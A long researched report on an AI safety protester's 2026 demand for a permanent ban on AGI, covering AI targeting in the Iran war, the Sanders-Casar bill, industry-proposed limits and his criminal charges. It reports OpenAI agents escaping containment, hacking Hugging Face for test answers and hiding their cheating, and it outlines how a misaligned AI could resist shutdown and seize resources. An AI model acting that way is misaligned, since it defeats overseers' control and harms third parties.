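The number of targets in Iran that came from AI is less clear. The Decoder reports that Maven with Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and O'Connor writes that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Neither article shows that the two lists were the same, and some of the strikes were Israeli, so the similar numbers don't establish that the military struck whatever the software proposed. By April 8 the White House was counting more than 13,000 targets struck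 by US forces, but it did not say how many a person had found first.

### What people still decided

Under US military doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike a target and must distinguish military sites from civilian ones. Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone gives the order. Staff may also check whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, an optional step called target vetting.

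Cooper said in March that AI let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." Critics worry about that speed. A thousand strikes in 24 hours works out to one every 86 seconds. That average understates the time available to review each target a little, because many people can review targets at once and planners had probably prepared some of them well in advance. Still, Manson thinks the military's ability to cross-check targets is eroding. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House fears that human approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust what a machine tells them.

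Outsiders cannot tell how extensively the military uses AI. The Carnegie Endowment noted, when introducing a discussion with Manson, that the government will not disclose even basic facts about which AI systems it uses in war and how well they work.

### Whether AI played a part at Minab

Accounts of AI's role at Minab have changed over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably "human error in wartime." Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same from its own sources. In April, Crootof, a legal scholar, also blamed the Pentagon and listed Minab with earlier American mistakes, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, two years before Project Maven began.

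In a May article, Klare calls AI's role "unclear," but also writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised adequately.

Later reports described a larger role for AI in the strike. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the strike was a "cascade of preventable failures," including gaps in information about the site, cuts in civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

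These accounts can fit together. If the database listed the building as a naval facility, software using it would present the building as one, and a hurried reviewer might approve it. People would have made the original mistake, and AI would have moved it from an old record to a strike order faster than anyone checked it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but amplifies existing failures.

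That is the most plausible explanation so far, but it rests on unnamed officials and an unpublished inquiry. Even if Maven did recommend the school, human planners might have picked it anyway from the database, which had listed the building as a military site for years.

Central Command responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts favor using AI this way. An automated comparison with a public service such as Google Maps, for example, could have flagged the school for human review. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

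### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon set a Friday deadline for the company to lift its military limits or lose a $200 million deal, according to a Fox News headline. Anthropic did not give in. By May, Klare reports, the government had barred it from providing services to the military and recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it. Anthropic and the government were also fighting in court over who should control military AI.

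Claude was part of Maven on the first day of the war. The dispute was over two uses that Anthropic had refused, and neither was the kind of targeting that took place in Iran, in which AI helps commanders choose targets that a person then approves.

The dispute lends some support to Reichstadter's warning about surveillance, because the Pentagon was willing to drop a supplier for ruling out domestic surveillance in advance. That is not evidence that it was using AI to watch Americans or planned to. The change of supplier would also have been little comfort to Reichstadter, who had gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices and blocked the doors of OpenAI.

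Reichstadter's AI demand would not necessarily have stopped the military from using AI to choose targets in Iran. He wanted a ban on AGI and superintelligence. Maven, the software that matched drone images and sorted target lists, is neither, so it could have remained legal under his ban.

### The war since May

The war that Reichstadter wanted to end immediately was still going on seven months after he came down from the bridge. A settlement looked close for a while in June. The US and Iran agreed on a preliminary deal allowing two months for negotiations, and teams led by Vance and Iran's Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf began talks in Switzerland on June 21, according to AFP's *'Progress', say mediators, after Iran-US talks towards ending war* (2026). Attacks soon resumed. The two sides then agreed to halt them, meet again and let ships pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz, according to a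 US official cited in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*.

The two months ended without a final agreement. In early November, Iran held days of talks with Qatari mediators that produced altered proposals but no breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026). A week later, Trump suggested that diplomacy might still avert another major escalation, Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands* reports that Iran wants any interim agreement to also end the war in Lebanon.

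By mid-November the war had killed 23 American service members, up from 13 in late April, and cost more than $50 billion, by Zangas's count. Iran's forensic agency said in April that US and Israeli attacks had killed over 3,300 people in the country.

Talks remained stalled in early December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The US and Iran continued to exchange strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks. The US also continued to blockade Iranian ports, and Iran continued to claim attacks on ships in the strait. On December 4 an American F-16 went down there, and its pilot survived. Central Command's preliminary assessment was that another US aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake.

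## The demand for a permanent ban on advanced AI

In the statement TRT World published, Reichstadter urged governments to act immediately by "permanently banning the development of artificial general intelligence and machine super intelligence." He warned of an imminent "point of no return" in developing AI that could cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction.

### What he wanted to ban

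Reichstadter named only two kinds of system, both defined by their level of ability, though some headlines made his demand sound like a campaign to stop all AI. Software that reads medical scans could stay legal under his ban, as could a chatbot that falls well short of people at some kinds of thinking.

Reichstadter's statement includes no test for AGI, so it is hard to say whether the ban would cover today's best models. On September 3, four months after the protest, OpenAI released a model named Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman is right, the ban Reichstadter proposed as a preventive measure would now apply to a product people already use.

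Reichstadter's demand also went much further than a pause. He wanted governments to ban both AGI and superintelligence, and he named no condition for lifting the ban. In October 2025, Prince Harry, the former White House adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joined a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably," according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signers also wanted strong public support before anyone lifted the prohibition. SiliconANGLE (2025) described their statement as a call to suspend work on AGI, although the sentence it quoted mentions only superintelligence.

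### The argument

He never set out his case in one place. Put together from the statement and his interviews with Fox News and Democracy Now!, it runs like this:

1. The leading AI companies are trying to build systems that far outperform people at every kind of thinking.
2. People could lose control of such systems and die out as a result.
3. A point of no return may be close, after which nobody could prevent this.
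4. Talks are too slow for an emergency, so governments must ban these systems now and permanently.

The evidence is strongest for what he said about the companies' aims and weakest for making the ban permanent.

### The Sanders event

The Sanders event that brought Reichstadter to Washington was a roughly 75-minute panel at the Capitol on the evening of April 29, two days before the climb. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) gives the fullest account. The speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; and two Chinese scholars who joined online, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Most of the audience were congressional staff and progressive activists, according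 to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

Sanders said the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes." He said four companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on data centers in 2026, which he compared to paying for the Manhattan Project every three weeks. Hinton has put the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, and all four panelists agreed that such warnings were not overstated. Zeng said current systems already pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate how much the technology understands.

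The guest list drew more attention in Washington than the warnings did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI." Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported Sanders's reply that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could too.

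Reichstadter told Democracy Now! that the panel had discussed the need for a global treaty to stop the development of "really dangerous systems." Xue's proposals were milder. In his exchange with Sanders, the transcript of which Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance published as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he suggested that the two countries work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. He said China tries to balance innovation and safety, and avoids heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless the public is in clear danger. A government with that approach would not be an obvious early supporter of a permanent ban.

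### What the companies are trying to build

"The goal of the frontier AI companies is not to build chatbots," Reichstadter told Fox News. He said the core mission of all of them was to create systems that vastly outperform human thinking "in every respect."

Several companies have said much the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was starting to aim past AGI to superintelligence. That year, Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI," though they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

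"All" and "in every respect" overstate it a little. Anthropic describes its mission as getting the world safely through the transition to very powerful AI. Despite that difference in mission, it is still in the race, building models that compete directly with OpenAI's.

### Whether people could lose control

The usual argument for this danger starts with how companies make AI. They train a model on huge amounts of data and reward it for good results instead of writing its behavior line by line, and they cannot fully check what goals it has picked up. A system whose goals differed from its makers' would have a reason to avoid being shut down and to gather money, computers and influence, since these help with almost any goal. If it were also much more capable than people, they might not be able to stop it, and it could be dangerous without hating anyone. Krueger compared building superintelligence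 to "summoning an alien species" much smarter than us.

When Reichstadter climbed the bridge, this argument was still largely theoretical and rested on laboratory tests. Two months later, a real case came to light. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. According to Axios, the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, and that Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems.

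These cases are good evidence that developers can lose control of present-day systems without realizing it, but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI eventually found out. Researchers disagree about whether a far more capable system would seek power over people.

In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, wrote that the company had reportedly just dismantled the team that makes such assessments. Bilge works for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, but the report about the team came from the Financial Times.

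Reichstadter said that the leading scientists in the field "all recognize" the risk of catastrophe. Many do, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, with Hinton, has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. Tegmark told the Sanders panel that he thinks the risk of civilizational collapse is probably much higher than 20%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of researchers. The 2,778 respondents, who had all published at top AI conferences, gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The typical researcher therefore sees a risk, as Reichstadter said, but thinks catastrophe is unlikely. The survey took place in 2023, before any of the incidents above.

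### How close a point of no return might be

Reichstadter did not say what would mark the point of no return. He told Democracy Now! only that the danger was coming "a lot faster than maybe is recognized."

The most likely candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. If this happened quickly and without human control, people might lose the ability to understand or correct the systems before noticing that they needed to. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so the concern exists inside the company as well as among protesters outside its offices.

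AI is already speeding up AI research. In November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Well-specified tasks are the easiest kind to automate, and a doubled rate of improvement is far from a runaway process. Still, people who fear a point of no return had predicted this kind of feedback.

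Forecasts of when AI will surpass people vary widely. Krueger thinks companies could build superintelligence within five years at their current pace. In the 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, so even the cautious forecasts had been moving quickly toward Reichstadter's view.

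His word "imminent" therefore reflects a defensible minority view about when superintelligence might arrive. The claim that nobody could turn back afterward is harder to test. As long as AI runs in large data centers, a government that sees the danger could shut them down. The point of no return would come only once governments no longer notice the danger in time or the AI can prevent them from acting.

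### Why a ban, and why permanently

The record of voluntary promises is the best support for Reichstadter's view that talks are not enough. Sanders' office points out that in 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these commitments. It was promoting a bill at the time, but all three companies did go on to release more powerful models. If promises haven't worked, there is a good case for binding law.

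If the danger is that nobody knows how to control advanced AI, the natural remedy is to ban it only until somebody does. To justify a permanent ban, Reichstadter would also need to show that nobody could ever learn to control it, or that people could never reliably tell whether they had succeeded.

Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, prefers a conditional rule. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he endorses wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's nonprofit. Under that wording, companies could build more powerful systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance," that they can control them. This would give companies a reason to invest in safety research, which a permanent ban would not.

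A reasonable reply is that companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would press the authority to accept weak evidence, and that one wrong approval might be irreversible. But a later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban, so in practice the choice is whether companies would have to persuade a regulator or Congress.

### The fear of a first strike

Reichstadter also made an argument that does not depend on AI escaping control. He told Fox News that if China, Russia or another nuclear state feared that the US was close to a technology that would "render their nuclear arsenals obsolete," they would have an incentive to stop it "by any means necessary."

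The logic comes from nuclear deterrence, in which a country deters attack by being able to strike back. An AI that could track every missile submarine, disable command networks or guide a near-perfect missile defense would take that ability away. A rival that saw this coming would have to act before the AI was ready or accept being at America's mercy. The rival's leaders would face this choice if they believed the AI could do these things, even if it could not.

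Some national security thinkers take a version of this seriously. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centers. But they think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by discouraging such bids. Reichstadter's "any means necessary" covers both sabotage and a nuclear strike, but sabotage is much more likely, since the US could still retaliate after a nuclear strike.

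Trump has since given rivals more reason to worry. In September, he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised that the US would keep its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The argument supports an agreement between nuclear powers better than it supports an American ban. If the US stopped alone, China might take the lead, and American leaders would then have the same fear.

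### Objections

The simplest objection is that a ban would give up enormous benefits. OpenAI's leaders say AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that new technology raises productivity and creates better-paid jobs over time. Supporters of a ban point out that specialized tools would remain legal, but much of the value of the best models comes from their generality. A model that can read the literature, write code and check a proof is more useful to a scientist than three separate programs. A ban on AGI would give up that value, and whether it would still be justified depends mostly on how likely one thinks catastrophe is.

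Axios reports that some critics see talk of an AI apocalypse as another form of industry hype. But hype does not explain why people with no product to sell, or with jobs to lose, give the same warning. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Marcus objects that the Sanders bill focuses on hypothetical risks and ignores present ones. That complaint is a poor fit for Reichstadter, who spent the same week protesting against the killing of schoolchildren and warning about surveillance.

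Enforcement is a bigger problem. Someone would have to decide whether a model matches human ability, and models tend to be very good at some tasks and poor at others. Marcus calls the Sanders bill "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" and fears that authoritarian governments would game the rules. Inspectors could look for computing power instead, since large data centers use a lot of electricity and rely on chips from a few manufacturers. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who says that such efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. As these gains continue, a banned project will need a smaller data center.

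Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also want to stop this research, have described what enforcement might require. According to another Reason article, they would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight. They would also make AI research a crime and have an international coalition destroy rogue data centers, with airstrikes if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war. Reichstadter's statement does not mention enforcement. If enforcing the ban required airstrikes, it could cause the kind of war he told Fox News he feared.

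The most common objection in Washington is that China would keep developing advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's article says China is not slowing down, and Marcus calls a unilateral American ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind." Reichstadter addressed his demand to all governments, so the objection applies more to how a ban might come about than to the ban he described. Some AI company leaders say they would prefer a joint slowdown. Early in 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms. These remarks committed them to little while nobody else was stopping. Both appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

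There are small signs that the US and Chinese governments are moving toward cooperation. In October Bessent, who had criticized Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists, said the US would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The proposal is close to the emergency protocols Xue suggested in April but falls far short of a ban.

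A last objection is that a government able to inspect every large computer and imprison researchers would have great power, and might exempt its own military from the ban. This is awkward for Reichstadter, who wanted to remove the Trump administration but whose ban would depend on governments like it for enforcement. He could answer that it would be worse to have no ban, because a few companies or one government might then control the most powerful technology ever built. Altman and Brockman think competition between companies helps prevent such a concentration of power, but competition also gives each company a reason not to slow down.

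### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios, when he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, months after Reichstadter's protest. They released the bill on September 23.

It is close to what Reichstadter wanted. The official summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That covers AGI as well, although Roll Call and other outlets described the bill as banning only AI that *exceeds* human ability. The bill would also:

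- pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules;
- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with the "corporate death penalty";
- commit the US to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

Casar said the proposal would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games," according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

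The most damaging criticism concerns the drafting. The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason points out that, according to the sponsors' own press release, today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI." By their account, then, the bill would ban much of today's leading AI, including models that companies already sell, as well as future superintelligence, and Casar's assurance covers less than it seems to. Supporters might reply that models this dangerous should be illegal. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

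Some people who share the sponsors' concerns did not back the bill. Marcus supports a new AI agency and can see arguments for a pause, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach."

The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump told the UN that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. Sanders is still arguing for broader action. In early December he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to Newsweek, which is roughly what Reichstadter had wanted from him in April.

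Lawmakers in Britain are also seeking a ban, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). At the UN in September, world leaders called for pacing and coordination. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this but said the situation's urgency required practical solutions.

### The limits that AI companies propose

On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They wrote that "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI," something vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They said they would rather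 never build superintelligence than give up that control.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring such limits by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The *loss* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to what actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a floor that companies promise not to go below.

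Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to solve problems and write code through rewards for success. Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

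Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best ones did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov says is far from certain.

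| Proposal | What it would stop | How the restriction could end |
|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter, May 2026 | AGI and superintelligence | No end planned |
| Future of Life Institute's statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds people, and AI with "precursor" traits | No end planned |
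| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | AI beyond an agreed distance above human ability | Limits loosen as safeguards improve |

The companies' proposal rests on the same fear as Reichstadter's demand, but it would let them continue past the point where he wanted everyone to stop. It is also voluntary, like the earlier promises. In September, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI had urged governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

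### What the public thinks

Most Americans want AI to move more slowly or under stricter rules. In October 2026 the polling partnership AP-NORC reported that most adults think AI is developing too fast. In a national poll the Future of Life Institute released a year earlier, 73% wanted robust regulation, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.

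Sanders told his April panel that 95% of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, a figure Tegmark had also used. It appears to count everyone except the 5% who liked the status quo, so it would include people who had no opinion. The 64% figure is a better guide to public opinion, though it comes from an organization that campaigns on the issue.

Even that 64% supported waiting for proof of safety, whereas Reichstadter demanded a permanent ban. Neither this result nor AP-NORC's finding measures how many Americans would support a ban that continued after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

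## The charges in Washington and San Francisco

All three charges that police announced on May 6 are misdemeanors, according to The Washington Times. Together they carry at most about nine months in jail. Reichstadter was also facing charges in San Francisco for blocking OpenAI's doors, and he missed a court date there because he was on the bridge. No news outlet appears to have reported how either case ended. Wynd Kaufmyn's trial is the best guide to what Reichstadter might expect. Kaufmyn took part in one of the same OpenAI blockades and got 14 days.

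### The three charges in Washington

Unlawful entry is the most serious charge. The D.C. Law Library's *§ 22–3302. Unlawful entry on property* covers anyone who enters public property, or tries to, without lawful authority and against the will of the person in charge of it. It also covers anyone who is there without authority and refuses to leave when told to. Reichstadter's conduct seems to fit both descriptions, since the city had not allowed him onto the arch and police spent days asking him to come down. It would be hard for him to claim he didn't know this was illegal, because he had already pleaded guilty to the same offense on the same bridge.

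The maximum sentence is six months in jail for an offense on public property and 180 days for one on private property. A defendant in Washington can demand a jury when the maximum is six months, but not when it is 180 days. According to the defense firm Scrofano Law, prosecutors "almost always" avoid a jury by changing the charge to an attempt, which carries a maximum of 180 days. If they did so here, a judge would decide the case alone.

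A person commits "crowding, obstructing, or incommoding" by blocking or hampering the use of a street, sidewalk, building entrance or similar passage, and then continuing or starting again after an officer says to stop. The maximum sentence is 90 days, according to the D.C. Law Library's *Chapter 13. Disturbances of the Public Peace*.

The officers' instructions are easy to prove, but obstruction is harder. Reichstadter's lawyer could argue that he did not block anyone, because he was far above the road and the police closed the lanes. Prosecutors could answer that police had to close lanes beneath a man on an arch, and that he knew this from 2022. The argument for obstruction is strongest for Friday to Monday, before all the lanes reopened.

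The same chapter makes obstructing a bridge a specific offense, with a fine of $1,000 to $5,000 and up to 30 days in jail. It applies only to bridges between the District and Virginia. Both ends of the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge are in the District, so prosecutors could not use it.

Failure to obey an officer is a traffic offense. Pedestrians as well as drivers must comply with any lawful order from an officer with authority to direct traffic. The District's highest court quoted this rule in a 1999 case about a woman who had stood in the street flagging down cars (FindLaw's *Morgan v. District of Columbia*). The fine at that time was $100 to $1,000, and the court did not mention a jail term. D.C. Courts' *Traffic* (2017) listed the collateral for this offense as $100, which a defendant can deposit and forfeit instead of contesting the charge.

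A court could easily find that the order to climb down from the arch was a traffic order, since the lanes below were closed because of Reichstadter, though he might argue that it was not.

| Charge | Longest jail term | Largest fine | Usual prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful entry on public property | 6 months | $1,000 | US Attorney |
| Crowding, obstructing or incommoding | 90 days | $500 | DC Attorney General |
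| Failure to obey an officer | None mentioned in the 1999 case | $1,000 as of 1999 | DC Attorney General |

The fines for the first two come from a general scale that bases the maximum fine on the maximum jail term. WomensLaw's *§ 22-3571.01. Fines for criminal offenses* reproduces the scale.

### Why one charge was "federal"

After interviewing Reichstadter in May, Washingtonian reported that he faced a "federal" unlawful entry charge and a DC charge for failing to obey police. The unlawful entry charge is federal only in the sense that a federal prosecutor brings it. Unlawful entry is an offense under the District's own code, and the District's Superior Court sentenced him for the same offense after his first climb.

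In a state, a local prosecutor would normally handle all three charges. In the District, Congress divided the work between two offices about a century ago. Roughly speaking, the District's attorney general prosecutes minor crimes and the US Attorney, a federal official, prosecutes more serious ones, as the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *In re Prosecution of James Hall* (2011) explains.

The D.C. Law Library's *§ 23–101. Conduct of prosecutions* assigns the attorney general all violations of municipal regulations, which include failure to obey. It also assigns crowding to that office by section number. The US Attorney handles everything else, including unlawful entry, unless another law provides otherwise. Either office can handle a case with both kinds of charges alone if the other consents.

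Washingtonian did not mention the crowding charge. Prosecutors may have dropped it, perhaps because of the difficulty over who blocked the road, or the magazine may have left it out. Prosecutors do not have to pursue every charge police list at an arrest. In the Hall case, for example, police arrested a man over three gun and ammunition offenses. The US Attorney declined to prosecute one, and the attorney general then charged him with the other two.

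### The 2022 sentence and the June hearing

For the 2022 climb, Reichstadter received 18 months' probation, a $50 fine and a 90-day suspended sentence, which meant he would go to jail only if he broke the conditions. None of the reports gives the date of the sentence, but his probation had probably ended well before May 2026. If so, he could no longer be made to serve the 90 days.

A judge could still count the conviction against him, since the first sentence had not deterred him from repeating the offense and staying much longer. In his favor, he came down peacefully and closed the whole road for much less time than in 2022.

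He told Washingtonian that he had been "barred from within 100 yards of the bridge" and laughed that he could not go climbing "without getting in trouble." He also said he planned to move to the Washington area permanently, so the order could affect his daily life. His next hearing was on June 11, but no published report of its result has turned up. It is not publicly clear whether he pleaded guilty, is awaiting trial or had the charges dropped.

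### His arrests in San Francisco

According to Koch, San Francisco police had arrested Reichstadter three times at OpenAI. The first two were for protests, and the third, in 2025, was for violating a judge's order not to return. He has said he and others blocked the company's doors between October 2024 and February 2025.

KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group’s Criminal Trial* describes the third arrest. On Wednesday, December 3, Reichstadter announced on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI, and police arrested him outside its headquarters the next day. He was still in jail without bond on Friday, when he, Kaufmyn and Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner had been due to stand trial.

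The court first postponed the trial at a hearing on November 21, according to Levy (2025) in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, and later moved it to January 29. Outside the courthouse on November 21, Reichstadter said he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes" because his children's future was at stake. Kirchner did not come to the hearing, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

The January date evidently passed without a trial, since Reichstadter was due in court again on May 5, his fifth day on the arch. "I didn't quite make it," he told Washingtonian. He in effect chose the protest over the hearing when he climbed the bridge on Friday, because he could have attended only by coming down early, and even then the police at the bottom would probably have made him miss it.

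Washingtonian reported that a court had issued warrants related to his earlier AI protests and that he planned to deal with them that week. It did not say whether the missed hearing was the reason, though judges commonly issue a warrant when a defendant fails to appear. He may well have settled the matter, since he spoke to a crowd outside San Francisco City Hall on June 1, which someone avoiding arrest would be unlikely to do. No report gives a plea, verdict or dismissal in his own case.

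### The blockade of February 22, 2025

Kaufmyn, 68, taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. She became one of Stop AI's lead organizers after attending presentations that persuaded her that "every human life on Earth" was at stake.

On February 22, 2025, she joined a Stop AI protest at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street. KQED reported that Reichstadter gave a short speech and locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door. He, Kaufmyn and others then sat down in front of it.

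OpenAI called 911. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026). The protesters refused to move. Police detained several of them, cited them and cut the chain from the door.

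Some accounts exaggerate the blockade. Levy wrote that three members had "chained themselves to the doors" to stop employees from going to work, but on February 22, at least, the protesters chained the door, and the offices were closed for the weekend. The District Attorney announced that Kaufmyn was convicted partly for "placing a chain," but the announcement's summary of the evidence says only that "the protesters" did so and that she sat in front of the door.

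### The attempt to make Sam Altman testify

The three defendants readily admitted blocking OpenAI and wanted a trial to publicize their warning. Stop AI said it would be the first time a jury of "normal people" had considered whether AI could cause human extinction. The defendants' most prominent potential witness was Sam Altman, who has said the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us."

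In November 2025, a man tried to hand Altman a subpoena onstage at San Francisco's Sydney Goldstein Theater, where Altman was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The man worked for the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, according to The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Sam Altman Ambushed Onstage*. A security official took the papers, and the audience jeered as staff led the man away. Altman never touched the subpoena, but that does not necessarily make it invalid in California.

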